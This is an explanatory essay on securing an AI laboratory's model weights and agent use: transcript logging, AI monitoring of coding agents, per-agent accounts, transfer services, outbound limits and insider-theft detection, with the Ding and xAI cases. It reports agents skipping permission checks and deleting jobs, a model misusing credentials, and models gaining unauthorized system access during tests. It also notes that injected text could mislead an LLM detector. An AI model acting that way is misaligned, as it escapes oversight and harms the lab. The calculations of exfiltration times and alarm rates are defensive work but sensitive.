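A laboratory can log an agent's work without monitoring it. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic says it excludes some non-coding use from monitoring but logs most of it. Such use raises no alert, but someone can read the log after an incident. Logging everyone may conflict with privacy. In February, Anthropic reported that a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of monitoring, some because they used its coding agent, Claude Code, with user data that needed protection. For such work, a laboratory could encrypt the transcripts and require two people to unlock them after an incident.

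Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. Coverage was still incomplete when it wrote the August report. On August 31, it announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Approving commands out of habit

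Many coding agents ask before running a command, but Ruth's approval is weak evidence that she wanted or understood it. Claude Code usually shows the user any shell command that isn't on a list the user has already allowed. Almost all of these commands are harmless, which is probably why Anthropic found that employees reviewed them with little caution. Most users also let the agent edit code and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking, although employees often skim or read what the agent writes.

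The log should therefore distinguish between a command that a person approved, one that a standing rule allowed and one that ran without any check. People will probably read approval requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. *Best Practices*, Harvard's guidance on managing generative AI, recommends human approval for actions that are high-impact, sensitive, irreversible or visible to outsiders. On a cluster, these would include deleting a checkpoint or cancelling someone else's job, but not listing a directory.

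Anthropic also checks agents' actions afterward. In February, a supervising AI model examined at least 10 percent of the code edits and shell commands that Claude Code made for more than 90 percent of employees. In an early test, the supervising model flagged 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. In real use, it raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 21 people working full time. Instead, another model removed common false alarms, a third step summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

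By August, Anthropic had switched to newer models for this task, and researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week. According to thezvi, the filtering stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, which would cut 10,000 false alarms to 54, few enough for a few people to handle.

As of February, neither the supervising model nor employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the catastrophes the company was looking for. That is reassuring about sabotage, but the deleted jobs were probably an accident. A laboratory needs the transcript to explain an accident, even if no alert flagged it for review.

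### An identity for each agent

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first three are least privilege, traceable identity and auditability, which the report places under design and development, before testing and deployment. For Ruth's agent, they mean fewer permissions than Ruth has, an account of its own, and a record that links this account to her.

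The laboratory can do this with a launcher, a program that starts agents on people's behalf. Ruth enters the task, and the launcher assigns an account and writes a record to the log server before it starts the agent:

```
15:10:00 UTC  task=5120  account=agent-5120  owner=ruth  started_by=ruth
              expires=17:10  permission_checks=on  write=/scratch/task-5120
              instruction="Test ten settings on the small model, then cancel leftover jobs"
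```

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends a simple version of this, in which the script that starts an agent first saves the task number, command and target paths to an append-only log. The record then exists even if the agent crashes immediately.

If the agent needs a sub-agent, the launcher should also start that under another account and record which agent requested it. The sub-agent should never have more access than the requesting agent, or keep its access for longer. The launcher should also control the permission checks, so that outdated instructions can't turn them off.

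With the launcher in place, the agent's clean-up leaves a different entry:

```
15:41:17 UTC  login=ruth  account=agent-5120  session=655  scancel --user=agent-5120
```

If the launcher starts the agent from Ruth's session, Linux keeps her login ID when the account changes, so a single log entry identifies both the person and the agent. If a background service starts it, the login ID is missing, as it is for batch jobs, and the investigator needs the launch record to find Ruth.

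The separate account also limits the damage an agent can do. Slurm lets ordinary users cancel only their own jobs, so even a badly written clean-up command run from the agent's account can't cancel Ruth's other 25. Separate accounts might also have prevented the deletions at Anthropic, if the agents were running under the same account as the jobs they deleted.

Agents also use services that don't rely on Linux accounts, such as code repositories and ticket systems. For these, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the agent's token, the signed file it presents to a service, is equivalent to Ruth's own. With delegation, the token identifies both of them. The contents of a delegated token for a sub-agent might look like this:

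```
{
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-5121", "act": { "sub": "agent-5120" } },
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1796313600
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person the agent acts for. The outer `act` identifies the sub-agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that started the sub-agent. `scope` limits the token to reading tickets, and `exp` is the expiry time, 16:00 UTC on December 3, 2026. A service that logs all these fields records the whole chain from the request back to Ruth.

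Some products already support parts of this. Teleport can issue short-lived certificates to programs as well as people, which would let an agent on Ruth's laptop connect to the cluster with its own certificate. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in 2025, gives agents their own entries in a company's directory. Agents that run as editor extensions are harder to separate from Ruth's own activity, because the editor's helper runs them under her account. The laboratory could require agents to use the launcher to run commands on the cluster.

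Separate accounts cause some inconvenience. The agent can't open Ruth's unfinished code unless she shares it, and she may not be able to edit files that it creates. A shared directory for each task solves most of this. For everyday coding, one agent account per person may be enough, which would add 400 accounts. But one of Ruth's agents could then cancel another's jobs, so tasks on sensitive nodes should each have their own account.

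Someone must still answer for what an agent does. It seems fair to hold Ruth responsible for the task she set and the permissions she requested, and to attribute individual commands to the agent unless the records show she asked for them. Blaming her for everything would be simpler, but it would discourage people from reporting mistakes, as with misplaced copies.

### Keeping transcripts beside the kernel log

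The launch record contains the instruction but not the steps that followed. A transcript adds everything the model received and wrote, each command and its result, and how each command was approved. If it also includes each command's process ID, an investigator can match its lines to entries in the kernel log.

The transcript and the kernel log each fill gaps in the other. A transcript may contain a summary of work that the agent never did, but the kernel log shows which programs ran. The kernel log doesn't show why the agent ran `scancel`, but the transcript might show that the agent had listed ten jobs and assumed that nobody else was using the account. The reasons a model writes down may be incomplete, so investigators should treat them as evidence but not as conclusive.

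Coding agents often save transcripts in the user's home directory, where the user can delete them. The laboratory should also save a copy at the service that connects agents to the model, and send it to the log server. If 400 people each run ten tasks a day and a transcript averages 800 KB, the copies add 3.2 GB a day. Transcripts contain source code and research ideas, so they need the same protection as session recordings.

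No single setting should turn off both session recording and the controls that block actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse at the company, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the logging of their warnings. Anthropic had kept the conversations themselves, so it could later search them with a newer model. The search flagged 62 conversations that weren't part of security testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It could not search the deleted jobs because it had no transcripts of them.

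Each day, the laboratory can compare launch records, transcripts and program starts. If an agent process has no launch record, or a launch record has no transcript, the laboratory should ask for an explanation while people still remember what they were doing.

### No inherited access to weights

A program normally inherits the permissions of the person who starts it. If Ruth started an agent during a four-hour grant of access to the weights, the agent could read them too, although Omar had approved access only for her. Running the agent under a separate account prevents this, provided that the launcher also removes from the agent any Unix groups from Ruth's session, which Linux might otherwise pass on.

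The account also keeps the agent away from Ruth's passwords and keys, as long as only she can read the files that store them. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, very rarely used credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. If Ruth's agent does something similar, security staff can lock its account while she continues to work.

Anthropic expected not to give that model more access than a single insider has without further safeguards. This is a sensible upper limit but a high one for ordinary tasks, because a single insider at this laboratory can get permission to read all the weights. An agent can also work through the night and start other agents in parallel. Few of its tasks need the weights, since it can write and test most code on a small model.

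Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change a live system. That makes sense when the main danger is damage, but not for model weights, where the main danger is theft, which requires only read access.

An agent that needs to open the weights should have its own just-in-time grant. The request should include the task, the directory and the node, and the grant should end when the task does or after an hour, whichever comes first. In most cases, the agent could instead ask the laboratory's conversion service to do the work and receive only a completion message.

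## Giving large copies of weights an approved route

So far, Ruth has copied weights to the evaluation team with jobs she wrote herself, and the security team needed five logs to trace one of those jobs. An approved transfer route is a service that makes and logs these copies for her, so they are much easier to account for. If every legitimate large copy goes through the service, a large copy made any other way needs explaining, even if the person who made it had permission to read the files.

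This works only if the service handles nearly all of the copies. Suppose the laboratory's staff make 200 large copies a week. If 196 go through the service, security staff have four to ask about. If only 120 do, they have 80, almost all of them innocent, and will probably stop asking. Using the service therefore has to be quicker than writing a script, and the laboratory should have it working reliably before closing the other routes.

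### One transfer, from request to deletion

The following Tuesday, Ruth has a new checkpoint for the evaluation team. On the service's web page, she picks the converted model from a catalogue and the destination from a list, then enters the purpose and a ticket number. She can't paste in a destination from last month's notes, and this removes one likely cause of misplaced copies.

Before moving any data, the service checks that Ruth has a current grant for this model, that Omar has approved the transfer, and that the destination is approved to hold weights this sensitive. It also checks whether the destination already has a copy, since Ruth may not need another. Her grant can allow her to request transfers without allowing her to open the files.

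The service makes the copy with its own credentials. For each transfer, the access tool issues the service a short-lived credential that can read one directory and write to one storage location. The copy doesn't have to wait for free GPUs, and it continues even if Ruth goes home.

The service then compares the checksums of the original files and the copies, repeats any file that doesn't match, and writes an entry like this one to the log server:

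```
transfer=2093  requested_by=ruth  approver=omar  purpose="Wednesday's evaluation"
model=step56000-16bit  from=/weights/main  to=eval-main  files=400  size=2.00 TB
start=17:05:10  end=17:33:02  checksums_matched=400  delete_on=2026-12-22
```

The last field is the deletion date, two weeks away by default. Ruth gets a warning two days before and can ask for an extension. At ten such copies a week, deletion dates keep the number at about 20 at any time, instead of letting it reach 520 after a year, totaling more than 1,000 TB. Backups and old file versions can outlast a deletion, so the destination should either not keep them or delete them on the same date.

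A service that can obtain credentials for any model is a more valuable target than any engineer's account. Its administrators shouldn't be able to add a destination without a second person's approval, and the storage system should separately enforce the list of approved destinations, in case someone takes over the service or it has a fault.

A dishonest engineer could also request a transfer to an approved destination and take the weights from there, so each destination needs the same access and outbound limits as the source. These limits are harder to enforce when another company owns the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* describes this weakness in Anthropic's cloud hosting. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects its exposure to grow as it adds capacity from providers whose security varies. The laboratory should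 review a provider before adding it to the list of approved destinations, and remove it once it no longer holds any copies.

### Work that doesn't fit the service

| Task | Why the service doesn't suit it | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a damaged checkpoint | The engineer doesn't know in advance which parts she will need | Give her a short grant on a node with no outbound connections |
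| Saving and reloading checkpoints during training | The run does this automatically and can't wait for approval | Use the run's own account, limited to its own directories |
| Starting servers that run the model | Each group of servers loads the whole model, often at short notice | Use an account that can read released models but can't write files |
| Compressing or fine-tuning a model | The work creates new weights | Write the results to a fixed directory, from which the service adds them to its catalogue |
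| Sending a model to a new partner | The destination isn't on the list | Have two people add it, with an end date |

Debugging is the hardest of these because the engineer explores as she goes. To find out why one layer contains impossible values, Ruth might open 30 files in an hour and save altered versions of a few. She can do this on the isolated node, where the laboratory records her terminal and logs each file she opens. The node erases its scratch disk when her grant ends. If she wants a colleague to look at one 5 GB file elsewhere, she can send it through the service.

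With these exceptions, a large copy needs explaining unless the service made it, or a training or serving account was working within its own directories. The list of exceptions should be short enough for one person to review every month. Decoys need no exceptions because nobody has a legitimate reason to copy them, so even one copy justifies an investigation. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included fake model weights that would reveal unauthorized access.

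### Blocking outbound traffic by default

The service is easy to bypass if any node can send data to the internet. The firewall rule that stops development tunnels also prevents this, because it allows connections only to listed destinations. For a training cluster, the list can be short. Nodes need software packages, code, accurate time and somewhere to send their logs, and the laboratory can provide all of these from its own machines.

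Turning on the block without warning would break programs whose connections nobody remembers. For the first two weeks, the firewall can log what it would have blocked, so that staff can find the owner of each connection and either approve it or replace it. The resulting inventory of connections is also useful on its own. Anthropic reported in 2025 that limiting outbound traffic had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

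A block can also fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. Anthropic's own clusters weren't involved. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration, when it needed several.

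A test can catch this kind of mistake. Anthropic's spring 2026 risk update described automatic checks on new infrastructure code, such as a test that confirms two machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to. The invented laboratory can run a similar test once a day and after each firewall change, in which every type of node tries to reach an unlisted address that the laboratory owns. If a connection succeeds, the security team gets an alert.

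### Storage that refuses weights from outside the list

A firewall may not be able to tell two customers of the same cloud storage service apart. On Amazon's S3, the laboratory's buckets and a stranger's can share network addresses, so a rule that lets nodes reach one may let them reach the other. The storage provider can tell the buckets apart because it knows who owns each one.

Amazon lets customers attach a policy to the private connection between their machines and S3. This statement refuses uploads to any bucket outside the laboratory's own organization:

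```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-examplelab" }
  }
}
```

The policy also needs a statement that permits ordinary requests. The policy covers only requests that use this connection, so the laboratory should apply the same restriction to the accounts that can read weights, wherever they connect from. Within the organization, a narrower rule can limit those accounts to the buckets on the transfer service's list.

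Storage rules matter most for copies that a cloud provider makes internally between buckets, which neither the firewall nor a rate limit affects.

The rules can't detect weights by their content, so they have to block every upload, even a harmless one, from an account that can read weights. A researcher who wants to publish a dataset will need a different account or a separate publishing service, which is inconvenient but probably won't happen often.

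### How long 2 TB takes to leave

Some outbound traffic has to remain, and a rate limit restricts how quickly anyone could use it to copy a model out. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the rate, so the laboratory's 2 TB of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The table also includes the same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter and a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model compressed the same way.

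| Total outbound rate | Small model, 15 GB | Main model at 4 bits, 0.5 TB | Main model at 16 bits, 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 12 seconds | 7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 20 minutes | 11 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 33 hours | 46 days | 185 days |

The limit is only useful if someone responds before the copy finishes. At 100 megabits per second, a copy of the 16-bit weights that started at 18:00 on Friday would finish on Sunday afternoon, and a security team that worked only on weekdays would not find out until Monday. At 1 megabit per second, the team would have half a year to respond.

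The slowest rate would frustrate researchers, though. One megabit per second is 10.8 GB a day, or 27 MB for each of the 400 people. That is plenty for terminal text, but everyone would wait whenever a few colleagues opened large plots at once. A daily allowance works better because it lets short bursts through at full speed and still limits the total.

The laboratory already limits each person to 1 GB a day through the SSH gateway and notebook proxy. If all 400 people used their full allowance, 400 GB would leave each day, enough to move the 2 TB file in five days. A second limit, on the combined total, would prevent this. If each person normally receives 100 MB a day, the total could be capped at 40 GB a day. The 2 TB file would then take 50 days to move, and the 4-bit version 12.5 days. Staff would need to raise the limit occasionally, for example before a conference deadline, and should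 record who raised it and for how long.

### What makes the real time shorter

The laboratory should base its limits on the smallest file worth stealing. A thief could copy out the 4-bit version of the main model in a quarter of the time, and it may be nearly as useful. A thief could also copy out the small model within a day without exceeding the 40 GB total, so the laboratory has to rely more on access controls to protect it.

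Ten routes that are each limited to 100 megabits per second could together carry 2 TB in less than four and a half hours. The firewall should therefore count all outbound traffic together, over weeks as well as hours. It can exempt only the routes that need far more capacity, and those routes need other controls.

Serving the model to customers is one such route. If the laboratory sends out a million tokens per second at 200 bytes each, including formatting, it sends 1.6 gigabits per second, or 2 TB every 2.8 hours. A 1 percent increase would be hard to see on a traffic graph but would add up to 2 TB in under 12 days. Staff can't tell from the traffic total whether the extra data is text from the model. The serving software's own records can help, because the number of tokens it generated should match the amount of data that left.

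In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that goes further by checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault. Its stated aim was to detect tampering with its models, but a similar check might also reveal data in the serving traffic that the model didn't produce.

Training across two sites can need even more capacity. If the sites exchanged 2 TB every ten minutes, they would use about 27 gigabits per second, which rules out a useful rate limit. The laboratory should give this traffic a dedicated, encrypted link that connects only the two clusters, with storage rules and blocked outbound traffic at both ends.

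Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of a data center. Encrypting the disks, keeping the keys elsewhere and destroying old disks on site address much of this risk. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security goals for data centers to its roadmap because it was building more of its own data centers.

Some secrets are too small for any of these limits to catch, such as the 5 KB page of notes on a training method. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists a volume of roughly 10,000 transcripts as one criterion for a successful attack of this kind. At an assumed 50 KB each, these would take up 500 MB, half of one person's daily allowance. Preventing distillation depends on controls over how people use the model.

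### What laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most about its outbound controls. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said that of its more than 100 security controls, egress bandwidth limits were the most specific to protecting weights. It called the limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time, until even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. It also restricted where staff could store weights.

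By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called the limits preliminary. It wrote that they made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", a weaker claim than its goal from the year before. It also described rules, enforced by its cloud providers' tools, that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

The August 2026 report lists the same kinds of control, but the public version withholds caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits or the storage rules have exceptions. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. This suggests that at least some clusters didn't do so before, although the bandwidth limits were already in place. None of these documents gives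 a figure for the bandwidth limits, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take.

OpenAI's 2024 account of its research infrastructure describes a similar default, in which traffic can leave the research environment only for listed internet destinations.

Anthropic has also considered disconnecting its weights from outside networks altogether. In 2025 it described bandwidth limits as a step toward this, in case it became necessary. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety roadmap, includes a plan from February 2026 to simulate isolated networks with a few limited remote connections to find out how much they would slow work. In May, the company doubted that isolation was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure lost productivity, though its update doesn't include any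 figures. It planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but had put little work into the matching physical security.

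## Telling a researcher's bulk copy from theft

The transfer service leaves security staff with only a few large copies a week to ask about. But copying is one kind of bulk weight operation, and most of the others don't go through the service. A thief may also have a genuine request and a colleague's approval. Staff need to know what ordinary operations look like before they can judge whether one is suspicious.

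### Ordinary reasons to read or move a whole model

| Operation | Why people do it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a checkpoint | A run that stops can resume from it | The run's own account writes 14 TB in 1,024 files every four hours |
| Reshaping | Files saved by 1,024 GPUs may not load on 256 | A job reads 14 TB and writes 14 TB in 256 larger files |
| Converting | Evaluation and serving need smaller files | A job reads 14 TB and writes 2 TB, or reads 2 TB and writes 0.5 TB |
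| Evaluating | Each group of test machines loads the whole model | Several groups of nodes each read 2 TB and write a few megabytes of scores |
| Fine-tuning | Further training adapts the model to a task | A job reads 2 TB once, then writes new checkpoints with different contents |
| Moving between sites | Another cluster has free GPUs | 2 TB crosses the network, and the transfer service logs it |

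A thief who compressed the model and sent it out would leave much the same traces as a conversion followed by a move between sites. The amount of data doesn't distinguish the two, because a theft of 0.5 or 2 TB is in the middle of the normal range. An alarm set at 10 TB would miss the theft and go off for every saved checkpoint, while one set at 0.4 TB would catch the theft but also go off for every operation in the table.

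Comparing the amounts of data read and written is a little more useful, because staff can check whether the ratio fits the reason the engineer gave. The ratio is seven to one for converting a full checkpoint to 16-bit weights, and four to one for compressing those weights to 4 bits. But it is the same for an honest conversion and a dishonest one, since both produce the same files.

### One theft among 150,000 operations

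Suppose each of the 60 people who handle weights performs ten bulk operations a day, including those that their approved jobs carry out. Over 250 working days, that makes 150,000 operations a year. Suppose one of those operations is a theft, and the laboratory's detector has a 90 percent chance of catching it.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
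| 1% | 1,500 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 150 | 0.6% |
| 0.005% | 7.5 | 11% |

If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest operations, fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms would be real. Each of the 60 people would have to explain a flagged operation about every two weeks. Reviewers would see at most one real theft a year and would probably start dismissing alarms unread, as Omar might with access requests. For one alarm in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.005 percent. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting network intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

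The calculation also shows which evidence is worth collecting. Before anyone looks at the logs, the odds that a given operation is the theft are about 1 to 150,000. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how much more often it occurs in thefts than in honest work. If 40 percent of thefts and 10 percent of honest operations happen at night, the odds for a copy made at night are four times as high, but still only 1 to 37,500. If 90 percent of thefts send data somewhere the laboratory doesn't control, and one honest operation in 50,000 does so by mistake, the odds for an operation that sends data there are 45,000 times the original odds, or about 1 to 3.3. That is a 23 percent chance of theft.

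These rates are invented, and multiplying several of them is valid only if the signs occur independently, which they often don't. An emergency repair may involve an unusual hour, an unfamiliar destination and commands typed by hand, so treating these as three independent clues would greatly overstate the evidence against an honest engineer.

A second stage of review can remove many false alarms. Anthropic's filter for alerts about coding agents cut the number of alerts by a factor of about 185. The same reduction would lower a 1 percent false-alarm rate to 0.0054 percent, which would be just enough here if the filter didn't also discard the alert about the theft.

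The laboratory can check its false-alarm rate in less than five months, which is enough time for about 60,000 honest operations. If none of them causes a false alarm, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.005 percent. It can't check the 90 percent figure this way because it has no thefts to count.

### Evidence that helps, strongest first

A destination outside the laboratory's control is the strongest evidence of theft because legitimate work almost never requires one. Software can check each destination against the approved list without knowing how the researcher usually works. This evidence can come too late unless firewall and storage rules also block transfers to outside destinations, and an approved destination doesn't prove that a copy is legitimate.

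The next step is to check whether the operation matches an approved request and the job that was supposed to carry it out. Software can join the access, scheduler, kernel, storage and network logs, then compare the model, directories, destination, amount of data, time and code version. If Ruth's request covers one checkpoint and her job opened three, the other two remain unexplained. A missing request is suspicious only where the laboratory requires one. A match makes theft less likely but doesn't rule it out.

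The chain of programs is somewhat weaker evidence. In an approved conversion, the scheduler starts the job, the job starts Python, and Python runs the approved script. If the kernel log instead shows a shell starting an archiving program and then an upload tool, that activity was not the approved conversion. Researchers improvise, especially when debugging, so an unfamiliar program alone means little, but steps with no technical purpose are more suspicious. An engineer might have a good reason to put 400 files in one archive, but is less likely to have one for naming model files as if they were holiday photos.

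People convert a model in order to use it, so converted files that nobody loads are worth noticing. After someone compresses the weights to 4 bits, an evaluation job or a server should load the new files, usually within days. If nothing has loaded them after a week, staff can ask what they were for. But researchers often abandon experiments, and a week is a long time to wait if the files were stolen.

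A change in someone's habits is the weakest evidence of theft. New employees have no history to compare with, deadlines change everyone's hours, and a person who steals the model during their usual work may not change their habits. Comparing people with their team removes some false alarms. If all six members of a team start compressing models in the same week, they have probably begun a new project. I would use habits mainly to decide which unexplained operations to look at first.

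A resignation is a good reason to review a person's earlier transfers, since the records already exist and the search takes little time. Nationality shouldn't count as evidence, because a trait that many of the 60 share hardly changes odds of 1 to 150,000, and singling people out for it would drive away honest researchers.

### Three copies

At 02:10 on Sunday, Ruth copied a full 14 TB checkpoint to a second site. She typed an `rsync` command by hand, the destination directory was less than an hour old, and the transfer service had no record of the copy. She had never done anything like this at night. But the main storage system was losing disks and had taken down the transfer service, so the on-call engineer had asked her to save the latest checkpoint. Two people had added the directory to the approved list at 01:15, and the emergency access record described the fault. The training run resumed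 from her copy later that morning.

On Tuesday, Paul, another engineer, asks for a 4-bit version of the main model in the `eval-main` bucket, to test it on smaller GPUs. His project plans include this test. Omar approves the request, a job runs the approved script, and an evaluation server loads the files that evening. On Thursday, a program running under Paul's account on an evaluation node reads all 0.5 TB again and tries to connect to an unlisted address. The firewall blocks the connection and raises an alert.

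Even on closer examination, Tuesday's copy would have looked the same as an honest engineer's. The useful evidence came from following the files afterwards, so the laboratory should link each later read of an approved copy to its transfer number until the deletion date. Without its outbound block, the evaluation cluster would have logged the theft only once it was under way.

The third engineer, Ines, has a four-hour grant to "try compression for smaller GPUs". She reads the 16-bit weights in a notebook and writes a 0.5 TB version to a scratch directory instead of the fixed directory for new weights. Nobody evaluates it, and an automatic clean-up deletes it on Friday. She says her first results were poor and she moved on.

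The scratch system doesn't log reads, so nobody can tell whether someone else copied the files before Friday. The node sent 1.3 TB to other machines in the cluster that week, but six jobs shared it and the network log doesn't separate their traffic. An abandoned experiment is by far the most likely explanation, but the logs would look the same if she had left the files for someone else to collect.

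| Evidence | Ruth's emergency copy | Paul's theft | Ines's compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | New, but approved | Approved on Tuesday, unlisted on Thursday | Scratch directory inside the cluster |
| Request and job | Emergency record, no job | Both match on Tuesday, neither on Thursday | Request matches, except for the directory |
| Programs | Shell and `rsync` | Approved script, then an unknown program | Notebook |
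| Later use | Training resumes from it | Evaluation server loads it | None |
| Habits | Very unusual | Normal until Thursday | New for her, normal for her team |
| What settles it | The approved destination and the emergency record | The refused connection | Nothing in the logs |

In Ines's case, staff should search the cluster for other files of the same size, start logging reads on the scratch system, and record the case as unresolved, with no action against her. Recording it as "cleared" would overstate what staff know, and "suspicious" would hold the laboratory's logging failure against her.

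### What detection research has measured

Companies rarely release logs of what their employees do, so most research on detecting malicious insiders uses synthetic data. The best-known collection comes from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* (2013) describes how it was generated. A widely used version, release 4.2, simulates 1,000 office workers for about 17 months and contains roughly 32.8 million logins, emails, web visits, file copies and uses of USB drives. Seventy of the workers are malicious. Some start working late and upload files to WikiLeaks, some look for a job with a competitor and copy data to a USB drive, and the rest are administrators who secretly record a supervisor's keystrokes.

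Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood used CERT data in *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020). Their system detected up to 85 percent of malicious insiders with a false-alarm rate of 0.78 percent. If that rate applied to each operation at this laboratory, it would produce 1,170 false alarms a year.

Other systems learn normal behavior and rank activity by how unusual it is, without needing examples of theft. Tuor and colleagues tested one in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), on a harder CERT release with five malicious insiders among 4,000 workers. On average, malicious activity scored as more unusual than 95.53 percent of all activity. If a theft of weights ranked at the same percentile, about 6,700 of the year's 150,000 operations would rank above it.

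Even these results may be too optimistic for a training cluster. In release 4.2, 7 percent of the workers are malicious, which would be four of this laboratory's 60. The simulated company has no job scheduler or GPUs, and its honest workers don't routinely copy the company's most valuable file. Researchers also know the attack stories in advance and can design their systems around them. Los Alamos National Laboratory released 58 days of real logs in 2015, but the attacks in them came from a team testing its defenses with stolen credentials, so the data is more useful for studying stolen accounts than dishonest employees.

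*Chimera* (2025) offers more direct evidence that CERT's data is too easy. Language-model agents played the employees of a technology company, a financial company and a medical institution, and carried out 15 types of insider attack. Existing detection methods had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT's. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected, and 1 is perfect. Chimera's data is still synthetic, so performance on real logs could be even worse.

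Language models can also detect insider threats. *Audit-LLM* (2024) divides the work among several agents. One breaks the investigation into smaller questions, another writes programs that search the logs for answers, and others use those programs to reach a verdict, debating it when they disagree. Its tests also relied mainly on CERT data. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for concerning behavior by insiders, which would be a better test because those logs are real.

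For this laboratory, a language model's main advantage is that it could read Ruth's stated reason and compare it with her script and ticket, which a purely statistical detector can't do well. If it read 20,000 tokens per operation at an assumed $5 per million, checking all 150,000 operations would cost $15,000 a year. The scripts and tickets could contain text that misleads the model, by accident or on purpose, so it shouldn't be able to cancel an alert about an unapproved destination.

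### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented case of an AI engineer stealing from an employer is Linwei Ding's. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he was authorized to read confidential information about the data centers. From May 2022 to May 2023, he copied such information into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal Google Cloud account. The department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* later put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

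Google logged certain transfers out of its network, uploads to services such as Google Drive, the addresses employees logged in from, and the times they used their badges. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked some of this data, but Google didn't discover that year's uploads until the end of 2023. Prosecutors wrote that Ding's use of notes and PDFs helped him avoid immediate detection. Changing the format didn't change where the files went, so Google still had a record of their destination.

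In December 2023, Google detected an upload to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything but didn't mention the earlier files or the company he had founded in China. Less than a week later, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of his own company. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after the first one. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. The clue that prompted the search came from outside Google's logs, but the same search on December 8, the day of the interview, could have exposed the uploads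 three weeks earlier.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft counts stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It is worrying that such a theft went unnoticed for so long.

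The judge sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Xuechen Li and xAI

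xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, discovered an alleged theft much faster. Xuechen Li was among its first 20 or so engineers and had access to components from across its technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. The company found the copying on August 11, in a routine review of logs from software that watches for data theft. That was 17 days after the copying but ten days after Li's last day at work.

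xAI alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. Enough of a record survived in the security software's own logs to reveal the copying. xAI also claims that Li admitted taking the files, in two meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement. He had earlier signed a certificate that he had returned everything. When the company later tried to inspect his accounts, it found that he had changed the password of the most important one on the day it first wrote to him.

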